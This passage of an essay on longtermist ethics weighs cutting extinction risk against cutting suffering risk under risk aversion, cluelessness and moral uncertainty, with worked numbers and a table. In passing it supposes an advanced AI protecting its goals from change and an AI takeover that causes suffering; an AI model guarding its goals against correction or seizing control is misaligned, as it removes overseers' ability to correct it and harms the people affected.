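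Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer that person a more practical reply. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to move probability from the miserable future to a good one than to extinction. They also think any realistic attempt to cause extinction would probably involve violence and could make lasting misery more likely. So risk aversion gives people a reason to reduce suffering risks directly.

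They also test Buchak's rule on a case with two planets. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations will become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they will all become utopias, worth +100 each. With *k* = 2, the gamble on one planet scores 0.7² × 200 − 100 = −2, slightly below extinction at 0. If we wait before ending our own civilisation, there is a 50% chance that we can also prevent the other civilisation. Yet waiting scores −15.5, while ending ours at once scores −2. Under the rule, we should therefore give up a chance to stop a gamble that it ranks below extinction. This seems to be a stronger objection to the rule than to survival.

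### When we cannot tell which way an act pushes

All these rules need probabilities. Greaves asked in *Cluelessness* (2016) what we should do when we can't foresee most of an act's consequences. For trivial acts, such as helping someone across a road, the unforeseeable effects seem as likely to be good as bad, so we can perhaps ignore them. Cases are harder when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

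Suppose a project lowers extinction risk by one percentage point. If half of surviving futures are good, this is worth +0.5, measured in hundredths of the value of a good future. The project also changes the probability of a miserable future that is 100 times as bad as the good one is good, but we know only that the change is between −0.01 and +0.01 percentage points. The project's total value is then between −0.5 and +1.5. We could take the midpoint and fund the project, but we have no evidence that the midpoint is the right estimate. If we refuse to choose a number, we can't tell from the calculation whether the project does good.

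In later work, DiGiovanni argues that "unawareness" makes the problem worse. We haven't thought of many of the ways our acts could affect the distant future, so we can't give those outcomes probabilities. We also have no good reason to assume that the possibilities we have missed cancel out.

DiGiovanni's beginner's guide gives a common reply, which is to look for states that the world might enter soon and then stay in for a very long time. We would then only have to predict which state we are pushing the world towards, instead of following every effect for a million years. For example, an advanced AI might protect its goals from change, so that its first goals shaped everything afterwards.

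Suppose the world will settle into state A, with a 5% chance of vast suffering, or state B, with a 1% chance. Making B one percentage point more likely lowers the risk of vast suffering by 0.04 points. But we might have confused the two states. If there is a 40% chance that A is really the safer one, by the same margin, the expected reduction falls to:

0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.008 points

If we can say only that the chance of confusion is between 30% and 60%, the effect ranges from a reduction of 0.016 points to an increase of 0.008 points, and we are clueless again. Lasting states therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. DiGiovanni accepts that it may be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks.

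Extinction is the clearest lasting state, so we can be fairly confident about which acts make it less likely, but we may not know whether the futures we save are good. With suffering risks, almost everyone agrees that less suffering would be better, but it is hard to know which acts will achieve that a thousand years from now.

DiGiovanni also suggests helping later generations, who will know more, deal with the risks. One way is to promote a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This requires less foresight, though we would still have to predict that the norm would survive and that people wouldn't misuse it.

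### Not knowing which moral view is right

Someone may also be unsure how much suffering matters compared with happiness. One response is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's value across moral views, weighted by the probability that each view is correct.

Suppose you give 80% credence to a symmetric view, with an exchange rate of 1, and 20% to a suffering-focused view, with an exchange rate of 100. The table repeats, from the earlier comparison, the value on each view of cutting extinction risk or suffering risk by a tenth, in hundredths of a good future. It also adds a hypothetical project that reduces both risks, perhaps by preventing a takeover by an AI that would often cause suffering.

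| Project | Symmetric view | Suffering-focused view | Expected, if a good future is equally good on both views | Expected, if a miserable future is equally bad on both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk | +0.98 | −1 | +0.58 | **+0.78** |
| Cut suffering risk | +0.08 | +8 | **+1.66** | +0.08 |
| Reduce both | +0.90 | +4 | +1.52 | +0.73 |

In the fourth column, the view with only 20% credence determines the answer because more is at stake on it. The last column keeps the same views and credences but divides the suffering-focused scores by 100, so that misery is equally bad on both views. The symmetric view then determines the answer. Each view implies how to compare happiness with suffering, but not how to compare its units with the other view's.

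With the good future as the common unit, even a tiny credence can decide the result. If you give 99.9% credence to the symmetric view and 0.1% to an exchange rate of one million, cutting suffering risk scores about +80 and cutting extinction risk about −19. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this. Suppose you handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility, and follow the moral views you find possible whenever they all agree. If even one of those views is reckless, you must be reckless too. Total utilitarianism combined with expected value is reckless, so almost everyone who accepts this method would have to be reckless.

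You could act on the view you find most likely. In this example, you would cut extinction risk and ignore a 20% chance that you were doing harm.

Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a "moral parliament" instead. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, here 80 and 20, and the delegates bargain over what to do. They negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the minority some bargaining power. If they failed to agree, there would be an 80% chance of cutting extinction risk and a 20% chance of cutting suffering risk, which is worth +0.80 on each view. The project that reduces both risks is worth +0.90 on the symmetric view and +4 on the other, so all 100 delegates should vote for it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't select that project in either column.

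The parliament also avoids comparing units of value across views, since delegates only have to rank options by their own view. A view with 0.1% credence gets one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes are on that view. This limit protects the parliament from fanatical minorities, but it would reduce the influence of a minority that was right about a catastrophe.

DiGiovanni makes a related argument for work on s-risks. Moral views disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all count severe suffering as bad, so reducing it should do well under moral uncertainty even if few views make it the top priority. Others answer that survival should come first because it gives people time to find out which view is correct. The table supports DiGiovanni's argument, since cutting suffering risk has positive value on both views and cutting extinction risk has positive value only on the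 symmetric view. But the symmetric view has most of the credence, and on that view cutting suffering risk achieves less than a tenth as much as cutting extinction risk. So a project isn't the best choice just because different views agree that it does some good.
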